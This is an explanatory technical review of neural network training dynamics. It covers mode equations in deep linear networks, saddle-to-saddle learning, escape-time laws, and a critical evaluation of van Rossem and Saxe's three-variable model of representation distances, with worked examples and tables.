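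Saxe and colleagues concluded that extra depth slows training only modestly. In their comparison, they adjusted the step size to keep each network stable and started the mode at a total strength of 0.02 at every depth. With five matrices, each layer then starts at a strength of 0.46, which is not a small initialization. If each layer started at 0.14, as in the two-layer network, the total strength would start at 0.00006 and the plateau would be much longer.

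Every layer of a deep linear network learns the same modes, so early and late layers alike represent both the broad distinctions between items and the fine ones. In a simulation with four hidden layers, every layer developed the same hierarchy of items.

### Unbalanced and misaligned starts

Balance is a mild assumption when the initial weights are small. As in the product network, the sum of c and d grows at first while their difference shrinks. By the time the mode is visible, their difference is negligible, and the mode follows the S-shaped curve as if it had started at a₀ = ((c + d)/2)².

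The product network with target 2 and starting weights 0.01 and 0 is a good test because its output starts at exactly 0. With a₀ = 0.005², the formula predicts that the output reaches 1.9 at time 3.56, the same as the full equations gave in the previous section.

If the imbalance is large, with the conserved difference λ between the squared strengths much greater than the singular values, each mode has a nearly constant mobility, as in the product network. If λ is also the same for every mode, all modes approach their targets at the same rate and learning is no longer stepwise.

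Misalignment matters more. The terms that couple different modes die away from small random starts, but Saxe and colleagues warn that their formula doesn't apply to a network that already contains substantial knowledge. Suppose the modes again have singular values 3 and 1, and balanced layers start with the product

W₂W₁ = [1.001, 0.999; 0.999, 1.001],

written in the basis of the two modes. The second mode already has almost exactly the right strength, so the scalar equation predicts that it will stay there. In the full system it drops to 0.06 by time 1.2 and doesn't get back to 0.9 until time 3.9.

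This happens because almost all of the starting weight lies along one hidden direction, which serves both modes. The first mode's input therefore also produces the second mode's output. Training removes this error by changing the weights so that the shared direction serves only the stronger mode. The weaker mode then has to grow again from the tiny weights along the other hidden direction.

Balanced starts with whitened inputs have an exact solution that covers such cases. Stack W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form a matrix Q, and let P = QQᵀ, which contains the network's map W₂W₁ as one of its blocks. Then

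τ dP/dt = FP + PF − P²,

where F is a fixed matrix with Σ in its lower left block, Σᵀ in its upper right block and zeros elsewhere. This is the matrix counterpart of τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), and its solution has the same structure:

P(t) = e^(Ft/τ) Q₀ [I + Q₀ᵀGQ₀]⁻¹ Q₀ᵀ e^(Ft/τ), with G = (1/τ)∫₀ᵗ e^(2Fr/τ) dr.

The outer factors contain the exponential growth, and the inverse in the middle makes it level off. A relaxed balanced start changes only F, adding −λ/2 and λ/2 along the diagonals of its two empty blocks. Equations of this type are matrix Riccati equations. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, 2026) credit closed-form solutions for particular balanced starts to several earlier works, including Fukumizu (1998), Braun and colleagues (2022) and *From Lazy to Rich*.

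These solutions still require whitened inputs, but unlike the scalar equations, they describe how a network unlearns old associations and how the relative scale of its layers moves it between the rich and lazy regimes.

### Inputs with unequal variance

Few real data sets are white. When the variances are unequal, the modes still follow separate equations if their input directions are the directions along which the input varies independently. A mode whose input direction has variance κ then obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − κa) and ends at s/κ. In general, though, multiplying by C mixes the input directions, and the separate equations no longer hold.

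Watanabe and colleagues analyse the simplest case of this mixing. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is 1 + ρ. The network should learn to compute a single number, βᵀx, where β is a vector of length 1. But Σ is proportional to Cβ, which tilts from β towards the spike.

In their main simulation, ρ is 20 and the target direction β is 73 degrees from the spike (a cosine of 0.3), but the input-output correlation is only 9 degrees from the spike. Small weights grow along the correlation, so the network starts out in a direction 64 degrees from β.

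Two variables are enough to follow what happens next. The variable w₁ is the strength of the first-layer weights along the correlation. The variable w₂ is their strength along a perpendicular direction, chosen so that the two directions together contain β. They obey

τ dw₁/dt = k r − r²(λ₁w₁ − νw₂) and τ dw₂/dt = r²(νw₁ − λ₂w₂), with r² = w₁² + w₂².

The correlation, of size k, makes w₁ grow until the network's own output cancels its effect. w₂ grows only because w₁ has grown, through the coupling ν, which is the negative of the covariance between the inputs along the two directions. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are the input variances along those directions. In the simulation, k is 6.4, λ₁ is 20.6, λ₂ is 1.4 and ν is 3.0.

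Three facts reduce the full system to these equations:

- The weights from all other input directions can only shrink, so they stay as small as they started.
- The remaining weights line up along a single direction in the hidden layer, so each needs only a strength.
- The conserved quantity linking the two layers makes the strength of the output weights approximately r, which removes a third variable.

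Training has two phases. In the early phase, w₁ follows an S-shaped curve, as in the whitened case, and levels off near √(k/λ₁) = 0.56 after about 1.7τ. The mean squared error falls from 2.8 to about 0.82, even though the network is still computing the wrong direction. In the later phase, w₂ rises to 0.90 while w₁ drops back to 0.44, and the network turns towards β. By the paper's bound for this phase, w₂ reaches 95% of its final value within about 4.2τ, provided that w₁ does not fall below its own final value first. No second plateau separates the phases, because the coupling starts to push w₂ as soon as w₁ is sizeable.

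The simulated network had 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 1,550 weights. It was trained on 10,000 examples from an initial scale of 10⁻⁵. In the plane of the spike and a perpendicular direction, its path lies close to that of the two-variable system, including at the sharp turn between the phases. Watanabe and colleagues plot this match but do not quantify the error.

The later phase disappears if the spike has no extra variance, or if the target is parallel or perpendicular to the spike, because ν is then zero. A larger spike speeds up the early phase. So does a smaller angle between the spike and the target, but it also slows the later phase by reducing λ₂.

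### Keeping the error small through a long plateau

Watanabe and colleagues also prove that the error of their two-variable system is at most a constant times the initial scale, at every time in the run. The exponential error bound from the previous section cannot establish this, because a smaller initial scale makes the early phase longer.

If the weights start at scale ε and grow at rate k/τ, they take a time of about (τ/k) ln(1/ε) to reach order 1. Over that time, the exponential factor in the error bound grows to at least about 1/ε. An initial error of size ε therefore gives a bound of at least order 1, however small ε is.

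Suppose the product network with target 2 starts at (ε, 0), and a modeller replaces this with the balanced start (ε, ε). This changes one weight by only ε, but it makes a₀ four times too large, because the correct value is (ε/2)². The predicted drop in loss therefore comes 0.35 time units too early, however small ε is, which is the same effect as doubling the starting weights in the first section.

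The proof fixes this by separating the directions in which errors grow from those in which they decay. Early in training, the half-sum of the output weights and the first-layer weights along the correlation grows, while their half-difference decays. Watanabe and colleagues choose the reduced system's starting values so that its half-sum equals the network's exactly. The initial mismatch is then entirely in the half-difference, where it decays. For the product network, the same rule replaces (ε, 0) with (ε/2, ε/2), which gives the correct a₀.

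The theorem assumes unlimited training data in a fixed number of input dimensions, and it doesn't give the constant, so the simulation is needed as well. The analysis covers only two layers, one output and one spike.

### A recurrent network with noise

A similar reduction exists for recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves at each moment. In *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) study a linear recurrent network with N noisy neurons and N(N + 2) weights that learns to keep a fading memory of a random input signal. When the weights start small, they line up with the least noisy direction of the network's activity. Three numbers then describe them: the input strength u, the output strength v and the rate c at which the memory fades. Without a penalty on large weights, noise of level σ² makes u² − v² grow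 at rate σ²v²/c, so u keeps increasing and v keeps shrinking even if they start equal. With such a penalty, noise above a critical level drives the output to zero. The main text gives no numerical measure of how closely the three equations follow training of the full network, and the derivation assumes small initial weights and a task with only one timescale.

### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

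In the two-mode example, training passes close to two saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum. At one saddle both modes have strength 0, and at the other only the stronger mode has been learned. Researchers call this stepwise training saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) argues that many nonlinear networks train the same way, adding one or a few effective units at each step. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across its input) or an attention head. As units are added, linear networks learn maps of increasing rank, and ReLU networks learn functions with more kinks.

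Their argument begins with two facts that hold for all these architectures. First, if a narrow network has zero gradient at some point, a wider network can compute the same function at a point where its own gradient is also zero. Second, wide networks have invariant sets on which they behave like narrower ones, such as the set from the previous section where two neurons are identical. In ReLU networks, the two neurons' weights need only be positive multiples of each other, and in linear networks any linear dependence between neurons is enough.

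For stepwise training, the network must also leave each saddle close to a set with only a few more effective units. Zhang and colleagues find two ways for this to happen in two-layer networks:

- **The output is linear in the weights entering each unit.** All units grow fastest along the strongest mode, as in deep linear networks. The data sets the order.
- **The output is quadratic in those weights.** The unit that starts largest runs away from the rest. In the simplest version, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when one that started at 0.009 is still at 0.08. The random start sets the order.

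The second case includes a simplified form of attention. Zhang and colleagues tested the two mechanisms' different predictions in simulations with three modes. Making all singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units sped up training in the attention model and hardly changed it in the linear network.

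Plateaus do not require small initial weights either. When a linear network started with large weights of low rank, its loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus. The plateaus depend on starting close to a set of weight configurations with too few effective units to solve the task.

This evidence supports the mechanism more than it supports any particular set of equations. The analysis of the dynamics is partly heuristic and covers two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their incoming weights. For ReLU networks, the theory identifies the saddles and invariant sets, but the evidence for stepwise training comes from simulations. The main text compares loss curves by eye and gives no numerical measure of the error.

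Networks with tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped function, are an exception and probably don't learn in steps in general. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so such a network begins like a linear one and its weights become approximately rank one. But once the weights are large, neurons with proportional weights do not act as a single tanh neuron, so no mechanism leads the network to the next saddle.

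Results for deeper networks mostly concern the first step. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the directions along which a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero. In the optimal direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This is a weak preference for low rank, since the guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues suggest that the network then visits further saddles of increasing rank, but do not claim to have proved it.

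Rawal and DeWeese's law for escape times comes with measured errors. It applies to networks with smooth activations that pass through zero with positive slope, such as tanh. These networks conserve the balance between layers only approximately, but Rawal and DeWeese show that the violation is tiny while the activations are small, so the layers stay nearly balanced through the first escape. The escape speed then depends on the data mainly through Γ, the length of the input-output correlation vector. Doubling Γ halves the escape time if the problem's other properties stay comparable.

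They tested this on targets built from several nonlinear features. They fitted one constant to 17 conditions and used it to predict the escape time in an eighteenth, repeating this with each condition held out in turn. The average error was 0.81%. When they replaced Γ with the sum of the features' separate strengths, which ignores that features can cancel each other, the error rose to 49%.

The law is less accurate when the initial scale is larger. In a test with four small layers and tanh activation, the prefactor, which the law treats as constant, changed by 0.3% when the initial scale rose from 0.12 to 0.18 of the escape threshold, and by 9.5% when it rose to 0.60. The law also predicted escape times on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one comparison, a constant fitted to one MNIST condition was enough to predict escape times for several targets and initial scales on both datasets.

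However, all the features in these networks begin to grow together during the first escape, in proportions fixed by the target and the input covariance. This is because the networks have a single output, so the input-output correlation is one vector with only one singular direction. A linear network with a single output has the same limitation, since the stepwise learning of Saxe and colleagues requires several outputs. Nonlinear features may still separate later in training, but the theory only covers training up to the first escape, when the weights that started small become too large for its approximations.

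## Two training examples as three coupled equations

The mode equations hold for networks without nonlinear functions between the layers. Van Rossem and Saxe developed an approximate model meant to apply to large nonlinear networks of any architecture. It follows only two training examples, an input x₁ with target y₁ and an input x₂ with target y₂, and describes how the distance between their hidden representations changes during training. The derivation has three steps, each of which adds an assumption.

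### Linearizing around the midpoint

Split the network at a hidden layer into an encoder and a decoder. If the two examples are close together, each map is nearly linear between them. Let H be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the input, at the midpoint of the two inputs. Let D be the decoder's Jacobian at the midpoint's representation. The representations then differ by the vector r and the outputs by the vector u, where

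r = H(x₂ − x₁) and u = Dr.

Write T = y₂ − y₁ for the target difference, m for the mean of the two targets and ȳ for the network's output at the midpoint. The two predictions are ȳ ± ½u and the two targets are m ± ½T, so the squared-error loss is

L = ½‖ȳ − m‖² + ⅛‖u − T‖².

The network therefore has to learn both the mean of the targets and the difference between them, but only learning the difference involves the representation distance.

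Small initial weights help justify the linear approximation because they make each layer shrink distances, and the two representations start close together. But training can push the representations apart, so the approximation must also hold at their final distance.

### Treating the Jacobians as free parameters

H and D are not weights. They depend on all the weights of the encoder and the decoder, and how gradient descent changes them depends on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe replace this dependence with the simplest possible rule, gradient descent on the Jacobians themselves:

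dH/dt = −η_h ∂L/∂H, dD/dt = −η_y ∂L/∂D, dȳ/dt = −η_m ∂L/∂ȳ.

This is the expressivity assumption, which treats the network as so large and flexible that its architecture does not constrain how H, D and ȳ move. The constants η_h, η_y and η_m are effective learning rates whose values the theory does not determine. In the projected equation, the true mobility matrix for H, D and ȳ couples their entries and changes during training, but the assumption replaces it with three constants.

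Van Rossem and Saxe motivate the step with universal approximation theorems, under which a large enough network can closely approximate any smooth function. Those theorems concern which functions a network can represent, not how gradient descent reaches them, so Van Rossem and Saxe present the rule as a modelling assumption and do not derive it.

The rule can fail in deep linear networks. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) found that the product of their weight matrices moves fastest along directions in which it is already strong. According to the mode equation for a balanced encoder with k linear layers, a mode of strength g moves at k·g^(2 − 2/k) times the gradient. With ten layers, this factor grows 63-fold as g rises from 0.1 to 1, so a constant η_h can be at most a kind of average over the run.

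The rule also fixes the number of layers at two. Van Rossem and Saxe note that, however deep the real network is, their equations are the same as those of a two-layer linear network with a bias and a separate learning rate for each layer.

### Fixing the direction

The model's three variables are the squared representation distance a = ‖r‖², the squared output difference p = ‖u‖² and the alignment variable

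w = ‖u‖² − u·T = u·(u − T).

Write X for the input distance ‖x₂ − x₁‖ and Y for the target distance ‖y₂ − y₁‖. The update rules for the Jacobians give

dr/dt = −½η_h X² Dᵀ(u − T) and dD/dt = −½η_y (u − T)rᵀ.

(Differentiating the loss actually gives ¼ in both places. Van Rossem and Saxe write ½, which only rescales the two rates.)

The equation for a follows directly, because da/dt = 2r·dr/dt = −η_h X² w. The output difference is harder. Since u = Dr, it changes both because the decoder changes and because the representations move:

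du/dt = −½η_y a(u − T) + D dr/dt.

The last term contains the product DDᵀ, which the three variables do not determine. So the third assumption is that r changes length but not direction: the two representations move straight towards or away from each other. The velocity dr/dt is then a multiple of r, namely r × (da/dt)/(2a), and the troublesome term becomes −½η_h X² (w/a)u. Now the system closes:

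da/dt = −η_h X² w

dp/dt = −w(η_y a + η_h X² p/a)

dw/dt = −½η_y a(3w − p + Y²) − ½η_h X² w(p + w)/a.

The sign of w determines whether the representations separate. If the output difference points in the target's direction but is too short, w is negative and the distance grows. If it overshoots, or if the targets are equal, so any difference is an error, w is positive and the distance shrinks.

The terms with η_y come from changes to the decoder D. They are proportional to a because changing D affects the outputs more when the representations are further apart. The terms with η_h come from changes to the representations. In the second equation, this effect is proportional to p/a, the decoder's squared gain, which measures how strongly the decoder amplifies the difference between the representations.

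Multiplying both rates by the same number only speeds up or slows down the run, so only their ratio affects where training ends. Van Rossem and Saxe expect that ratio to depend on where the network is split. A later split puts more weights in the encoder and fewer in the decoder, so η_h should rise and η_y should fall.

### The end state

The equations have no general solution in closed form, but the end state does. First, the error in the output difference can only shrink:

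d‖u − T‖²/dt = −η_y a‖u − T‖² − η_h X² w²/a.

Both terms on the right are negative or zero, so as long as the representations stay apart, training ends with u = T, which means p = Y² and w = 0.

Second, dividing p by a gives a quantity with a simple rate of change, d(p/a)/dt = −η_y w, and this is proportional to da/dt. So

p/a − (η_y/η_h) a/X²

is constant. It compares the decoder's squared gain p/a with the encoder's squared gain a/X², much as λ compared the two layers of the product network.

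Setting p = Y² at the end and equating the final and initial values of this constant gives a quadratic equation for the final a. Its two roots have opposite signs, and the positive one is

a_end = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²),

where a₀ and p₀ are the starting values and

A_high = a₀ − (η_h/η_y) X² p₀/a₀ and A_low = √(η_h/η_y) XY.

A_high depends on the random start, while A_low depends on the input distance, the target distance and the ratio of the rates. The equations also have a fixed point at a = 0, but it is unstable when the two targets differ, so the formula gives the only stable distance.

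For the following values, both rates, X and Y equal 1, so A_low is also 1. The output difference starts in the target's direction.

| Start | a₀ | Decoder's squared gain p₀/a₀ | A_high | Final a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains small | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Large encoder gain | 10 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10.09 |
| Large decoder gain | 0.01 | 10 | −9.99 | 0.099 |
| Both gains large | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

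The first two rows are the rich and lazy regimes. In the rich regime, training starts from a small initialization, and the final distance is A_low regardless of the random weights. In the lazy regime, the encoder gain is large and the representations hardly move, so the final distance is close to the initial one. Van Rossem and Saxe describe these cases as small and large initial weights, with the final squared distance tending to A_low and A_high respectively.

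The other two rows complicate that description. In the third row, A_high is negative, so it cannot be a squared distance. The decoder hardly changes, and the representations move to the distance at which the decoder's random gain gives the right output difference, about Y² divided by p₀/a₀. In the last row, both gains are large but cancel in A_high, so the end state is the same as from a small start. As in deep linear networks, the end state depends on the imbalance, here between encoder and decoder and relative to A_low, and small initial weights are one way to keep that imbalance small.

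Exact cancellation is unlikely with large random weights. To illustrate the role of chance, van Rossem and Saxe model the two squared gains as independent normal variables, each with mean and standard deviation G, and assume equal rates. The normal distribution is only a convenience, since a squared gain cannot be negative. A_high then has mean zero and standard deviation √2·X²G. For small G, the final a varies around A_low with a standard deviation of about 0.7X²G, so this variation disappears as G goes to zero.

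### The plateau at small weights

If A_high is zero and the output difference points in the target's direction, the three equations reduce to one:

da/dt = η_y a(A_low − a).

This has the same form as the equation for a mode in a balanced two-layer linear network, so a follows the same S-shaped curve. From a small start it grows exponentially at rate η_y A_low = √(η_h η_y)·XY, and reaching half its final value takes a time of about

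ln(A_low/a₀) / (√(η_h η_y)·XY).

Doubling the target distance therefore roughly halves the plateau's length. Growth is slow at first because the decoder gets little signal while the representations are close together, and the encoder gets little while the decoder's gain is small. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual amplification between layers the dynamical feedback principle. They argue that theorists should work out its consequences in layerwise linear models first, because it also explains phenomena in nonlinear networks.

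In terms of the three variables, the loss is

L = ½‖ȳ − m‖² + ¼w + ⅛(Y² − p).

The first term decays exponentially at a rate set by η_m, whether or not the representations have separated. In van Rossem and Saxe's standard task, the targets are 0.6 and 1.6. A network that outputs zero has a loss of 0.73, of which 0.605 comes from the mean and 0.125 from the difference. When training starts from small weights, the loss can therefore fall early to about 0.125 and stay there until the representations separate.

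Under Rawal and DeWeese's escape law, this logarithm is correct only when two layers start small. If three or more layers start small, no single pair of effective learning rates could give the right plateau length at every initialization scale.

There is no plateau when the weights are large. If we multiply a by G, and p and w by G², the three equations keep their form, except that everything happens G times faster and Y² becomes Y²/G². As G grows, the rescaled target distance goes to zero, and the equations approach those for two examples with the same target.

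### Examples that share a target

If y₁ = y₂, then w = p, and the conserved combination of a and p leaves a single equation:

da/dt = η_y a(A_high − a).

Its solution is

a(t) = A_high / [1 + (A_high/a₀ − 1)e^(−η_y A_high t)].

(The 2024 paper's printed solution omits η_y from the exponent.) A_high is never larger than a₀, so the two representations never move farther apart. If A_high is positive, they stop at a squared distance of A_high. If it is negative, they merge as their squared distance, a, decays exponentially to zero.

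Van Rossem and Saxe explain merging by the continuity of the decoder. When the network already gives the right output for one of the two examples, training can correct the other output by changing the decoder near the second example's representation or by moving that representation towards the first example's. Gradient descent does both, so the two representations move closer together.

In the isolated two-example model, merging from small weights is slow. With both rates and X equal to 1, a₀ = 0.01, and a decoder squared gain of 0.02, A_high is −0.01 and the squared distance takes 41 time units to halve. Under the same settings, a pair with targets 1 apart separates within about five units. Much of the contrast between the two kinds of pair therefore comes from different-target pairs moving apart while same-target pairs stay close. In a larger data set, other examples could speed up merging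 by raising the decoder's gain.

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, adapt the model to recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. The two representations are now the hidden states after two different sequences, and the training data contains N ways of continuing both. Because symbols are discrete, the inputs cannot vary smoothly, so the hidden states themselves take the place of the encoder's Jacobian as free parameters. The end-state formula keeps its form, with

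A_high = a₀ − N(η_h/η_y) × the average of p₀/a₀ over the continuations.

Two states merge if their targets agree after every continuation and A_high is negative. Suppose that each symbol read shrinks distances by a factor related to the initial weight scale G, with G below 1. If the shorter of the two sequences has m symbols and the shortest continuation has n, then a₀ scales roughly like G^m and the decoder's squared gain like G^n. The condition for merging becomes

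N·G^(n − m) > C,

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Longer sequences, more data and smaller initial weights all make merging more likely. If enough states merge, the network has only finitely many left, and it can then handle sequences far longer than those in its training data.

The midpoint model does not allow a pair to move apart before it merges, because when the targets agree, a can only fall. To allow this, the 2025 paper linearizes around a fixed point in the hidden space instead of the moving midpoint. In the resulting nine-variable system, agreeing pairs first diverge and then merge if the two states have different effective learning rates. However, the linear approximation gets worse as the states drift away from the fixed point.

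### What the fixed-direction assumption costs

The third assumption is easiest to test when the output is a single number, because the equations then form a closed system without it. The following calculation compares the three-variable model with the equations it was derived from, in which the direction of r is not fixed. It does not compare the model with a deep network, and it does not come from van Rossem and Saxe.

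With one output, D is a single row of numbers. Let b = ‖D‖² be its squared norm and s = Dr the output difference, now an ordinary number with target Y. The update rules for r and D give

da/dt = η_h X² s(Y − s)

db/dt = η_y s(Y − s)

ds/dt = ½(Y − s)(η_y a + η_h X² b).

No other variables appear on the right-hand sides, so a, b and s form a closed system. By the product rule, ab − s² is conserved. It is zero only if r and D point along the same line.

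In the three-variable model, p = s² and w = s(s − Y), so the equation for a matches the exact one. The equation for s differs only in having s²/a where the exact equation has b. Since s² cannot exceed ab, s²/a is the smallest value b could have. The output difference therefore changes either at the right speed or too slowly in the model.

The assumption thus holds if the starting weights satisfy ab = s², because conservation then preserves the equality and the model is exact. Otherwise, ab never equals s². With several outputs, the model is likewise exact if the decoder responds only to changes along r, since the update rule for D preserves that property.

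Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, exactly solve a two-layer linear network with one-dimensional data, for any width and initialization. The network's equations are the ones above, up to constants. They find that layers that start parallel stay parallel, but that wide layers with random weights start almost perpendicular. These wide layers then turn towards each other in the rich regime and stay nearly perpendicular in the lazy regime.

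A perpendicular start has s = 0. Set both rates, X and Y to 1, and let a = b = 0.01. In the exact equations, a and b stay equal. While s is still small compared with its target, the solutions are

a = 0.01 cosh(t) in the exact equations, and

a = 0.01 cosh²(t/2) in the three-variable model.

As t grows, cosh(t) approaches e^t/2 and cosh²(t/2) approaches e^t/4, so after the first few units of time the model's a is about half the exact value. Because growth is exponential, the model then reaches a given value of a about ln 2 = 0.69 time units later than the exact solution does.

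The delay persists through the rest of the run. Eliminating a and b gives

ds/dt = (1 − s)√(s² + 0.01²) in the exact equations, and

ds/dt = (1 − s)√(s² + 0.005²) in the model.

The model's output difference moves exactly as if a and b had started at half their true value. The same holds at every initial scale:

| a and b at the start | Time until s = 0.5, exact | Same time, model | Final a, exact | Final a, model |
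|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 10.05 | 10.10 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 5.29 | 5.99 | 1.00005 | 1.0050 |
| 0.0001 | 9.90 | 10.60 | 1.000000005 | 1.00005 |

Both relative errors shrink as the initial weights get smaller. When a and b start at 0.01, the delay is 13% of the time to s = 0.5, and the error in the final squared distance is about 0.5%. When they start at 0.0001, these figures fall to 7% and 0.005%. But during the fast rise, the delay of ln 2 produces a gap of up to 0.17 between the two output differences, however small the initial weights are.

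Fitting the learning rates can hide part of the model's delay. For the start at 0.01, raising both rates by 13% makes the model reach s = 0.5 at the right time and leaves its end state unchanged, but the rise from 10% to 90% of the target then takes 3.9 units of time instead of 4.4. At large weights, fitting can remove almost all of the timing error. For the start at 10, the model runs at about half the correct speed throughout, so doubling both rates corrects its timing. But the end state depends only on the ratio of the rates, so the model still predicts that a grows by 0.10, when the exact increase is 0.05.

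## How the three-variable model compares with full training runs

Both the three-variable model and the exact equations behind it treat the encoder and decoder as freely adjustable linear maps, so neither is guaranteed to describe a real network. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the model on data sets ranging from two examples to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

### Fitting two constants to three curves

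Van Rossem and Saxe started with two examples, the inputs −1 and −0.5 with targets 0.6 and 1.6. Their default network had 20 fully connected hidden layers of 500 leaky ReLU units, and they measured the representation distance at the layer halfway through. After training the network for 6,000 epochs, they chose η_h and η_y to minimize the fit loss, which is the sum of squared differences between the model's and the network's curves for a, p and w over the whole run.

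They repeated this with ten variants. Five changed the structure, using convolutional layers, skip connections, only two hidden layers, only 50 units per layer, or dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each step. The other five replaced leaky ReLU with ReLU, ELU, tanh, swish or no nonlinearity. In their plots, the model follows all three curves quite well for every network, with different constants for each. They also compared the model with the training loss, keeping the first two constants and fitting η_m as a third.

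However, they set the scale of the starting weights separately for each variant so that each would train in the rich regime. The gain, a multiplier on a standard random initialization, ranged from 0.1 for the network with skip connections to 1.7 for the one with swish. The experiment therefore shows that the model fits each architecture at some starting scale, but not that one scale works for all of them.

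Van Rossem and Saxe checked whether fitting two free constants would produce this match whatever equations they used. They made four small changes to the model and refitted each altered version to the default network.

| Version of the equations | Fit loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 |
| Extra factor of 2 | 15.35 |
| One quantity squared | 16.61 |
| One minus sign removed | 2.99 |
| One term removed | 5.64 |

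So the form of the equations matters, at least for this network. But the altered versions are implausible as theories of training. A more demanding test would use the exact single-output equations from the previous section, which have the same two constants but let the representations rotate. Van Rossem and Saxe did not fit those, so their control provides little evidence about how much the fixed-direction assumption reduces accuracy.

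### Predicting the end state

In a stricter test, van Rossem and Saxe fitted the rates at an input distance of 0.5 and a target distance of 1, averaging them over 50 runs for each architecture. They then used these fixed rates to predict the final representation distance for every combination of five input distances between 0.5 and 1.5 and five target distances between 0 and 1, with one run per combination.

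At small initial weights, the model predicts a final squared distance of A_low, which is proportional to XY. Tripling the input distance should therefore triple this value, and equal targets should make it zero. The fitted rates determine only the constant of proportionality, so the grid tests whether the final squared distance scales with XY.

Van Rossem and Saxe plot the runs against this prediction and present the plot as support for the formula, but they do not report a numerical error. They also discarded runs that did not converge, without saying how many. If such runs were more common at some distances than at others, the plot would show only the combinations that were easy to train.

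The choice of layer makes the test easier to pass than it looks. Consider a balanced deep linear network with N weight matrices and with inputs and targets centred on zero. By the end of training, the matrices share the total gain Y/X equally, so after k of them the squared representation distance is

X² (Y/X)^(2k/N).

Halfway through the network, this quantity is exactly XY, as in the three-variable model. Three quarters of the way through, it is X^(1/2)Y^(3/2), so doubling the target distance multiplies it by 2.8 instead of the 2 that the model predicts. Van Rossem and Saxe tested the model's rule only at the halfway layer, where a network can match it even if its encoder and decoder don't have the constant learning rates that the model assumes.

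### Large initial weights and early layers

When van Rossem and Saxe raised the gain of the default network from 0.9 to 1.1 and then 1.3, the initial plateau disappeared and decay began immediately, as the model predicts. At 1.4, the model no longer matched the network. They attribute the mismatch to a failure of the linear approximation, because the two representations start far apart at this gain.

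Such small changes in gain matter because they compound across layers. In a wide layer of ReLU units, a gain of g multiplies squared distances by about g²/2, and leaky ReLU units with a small slope behave almost identically. Ten such layers shrink squared distances to about 0.0001 of their original size at a gain of 0.9, 0.007 at 1.1, 0.19 at 1.3 and 0.82 at 1.4. A gain of √2 (about 1.41) keeps distances roughly constant from layer to layer, so it is a standard choice for deep ReLU networks. The "very high" weights at which the model fails are therefore close to those ordinarily used.

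The linear approximation cannot be wrong at the start of these runs, though. The biases start at zero, so doubling the input of a leaky ReLU network doubles its output, and because both inputs are negative, the network is exactly linear between them. Its output at −1 therefore starts out twice its output at −0.5. Training has to change that ratio, since the targets are 0.6 at −1 and 1.6 at −0.5. If the approximation fails, it does so during training, as biases grow and units switch on or off between the two inputs. The other two assumptions could fail in the same run, and the published comparison does not separate the effects of the three.

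Van Rossem and Saxe also moved the split between encoder and decoder from layer to layer in the default network, refitting the rates each time, and found that the model was accurate only in the second half. They again attribute the failure to the linear approximation, since at small weights each layer brings the two representations closer together, so they are still relatively far apart in the early layers. But an early split also leaves the encoder with only a few layers, so it is less plausible that the encoder can move freely. In the second half, the fitted encoder rate rose with depth and the decoder rate fell, as they expected from the number of weights on each side. In the earlier layers, the decoder rate seemed to rise with depth instead.

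The model also fits poorly when the optimizer is Adam, and the mismatch is worst early in training. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which breaks the model's assumption that training follows the gradient. The model still predicted well which representations end up close together under Adam.

### Why a two-layer network fails on XOR

The XOR task has four examples, with target 0 for the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) and target 1 for (1,0) and (0,1). If the model applies to each pair separately, small initial weights should make the representations merge within both same-target pairs, while large ones should leave all four apart. Van Rossem and Saxe used the rates they had already fitted on two examples, so they had no new constants to adjust. The 20-layer network matched the predicted distances across a range of initial scales. But a network with one hidden layer, started from small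 weights, merged only one of the two pairs.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this failure to the expressivity assumption, which does fail here. A leaky ReLU unit gives different outputs for different total inputs, so two examples have the same hidden representation only if every unit receives the same total from both. For (0,0) and (1,1) to share a representation, each unit's two incoming weights must add up to zero, and for (1,0) and (0,1) to share one, the two weights must be equal. Both conditions hold only if all these weights are zero, in which case all four examples share one representation and the network cannot solve the task.

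An encoder with one hidden layer cannot produce the predicted representation, however long it trains. A deeper encoder can, because its later layers operate on the output of earlier nonlinear layers. The three-variable model has no variable for what an encoder can represent, so it gives the same prediction for both.

### Many examples at once

The model treats two examples in isolation, but in a larger data set every weight update also depends on all the other examples. Van Rossem and Saxe first looked at a task where the model's prediction is easy to recognize by eye. Its 1,800 inputs are 5-by-5-pixel images of a blurred spot, at 30 by 30 positions in each of two contexts. The network must give the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Images that differ only in the irrelevant position have the same target, so their representations should merge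 when the weights are small.

In a five-layer tanh network, the representations in each context collapsed from a square to a line when the initial weights were small, but stayed square when they were large. Flesch and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast in a two-layer ReLU network.

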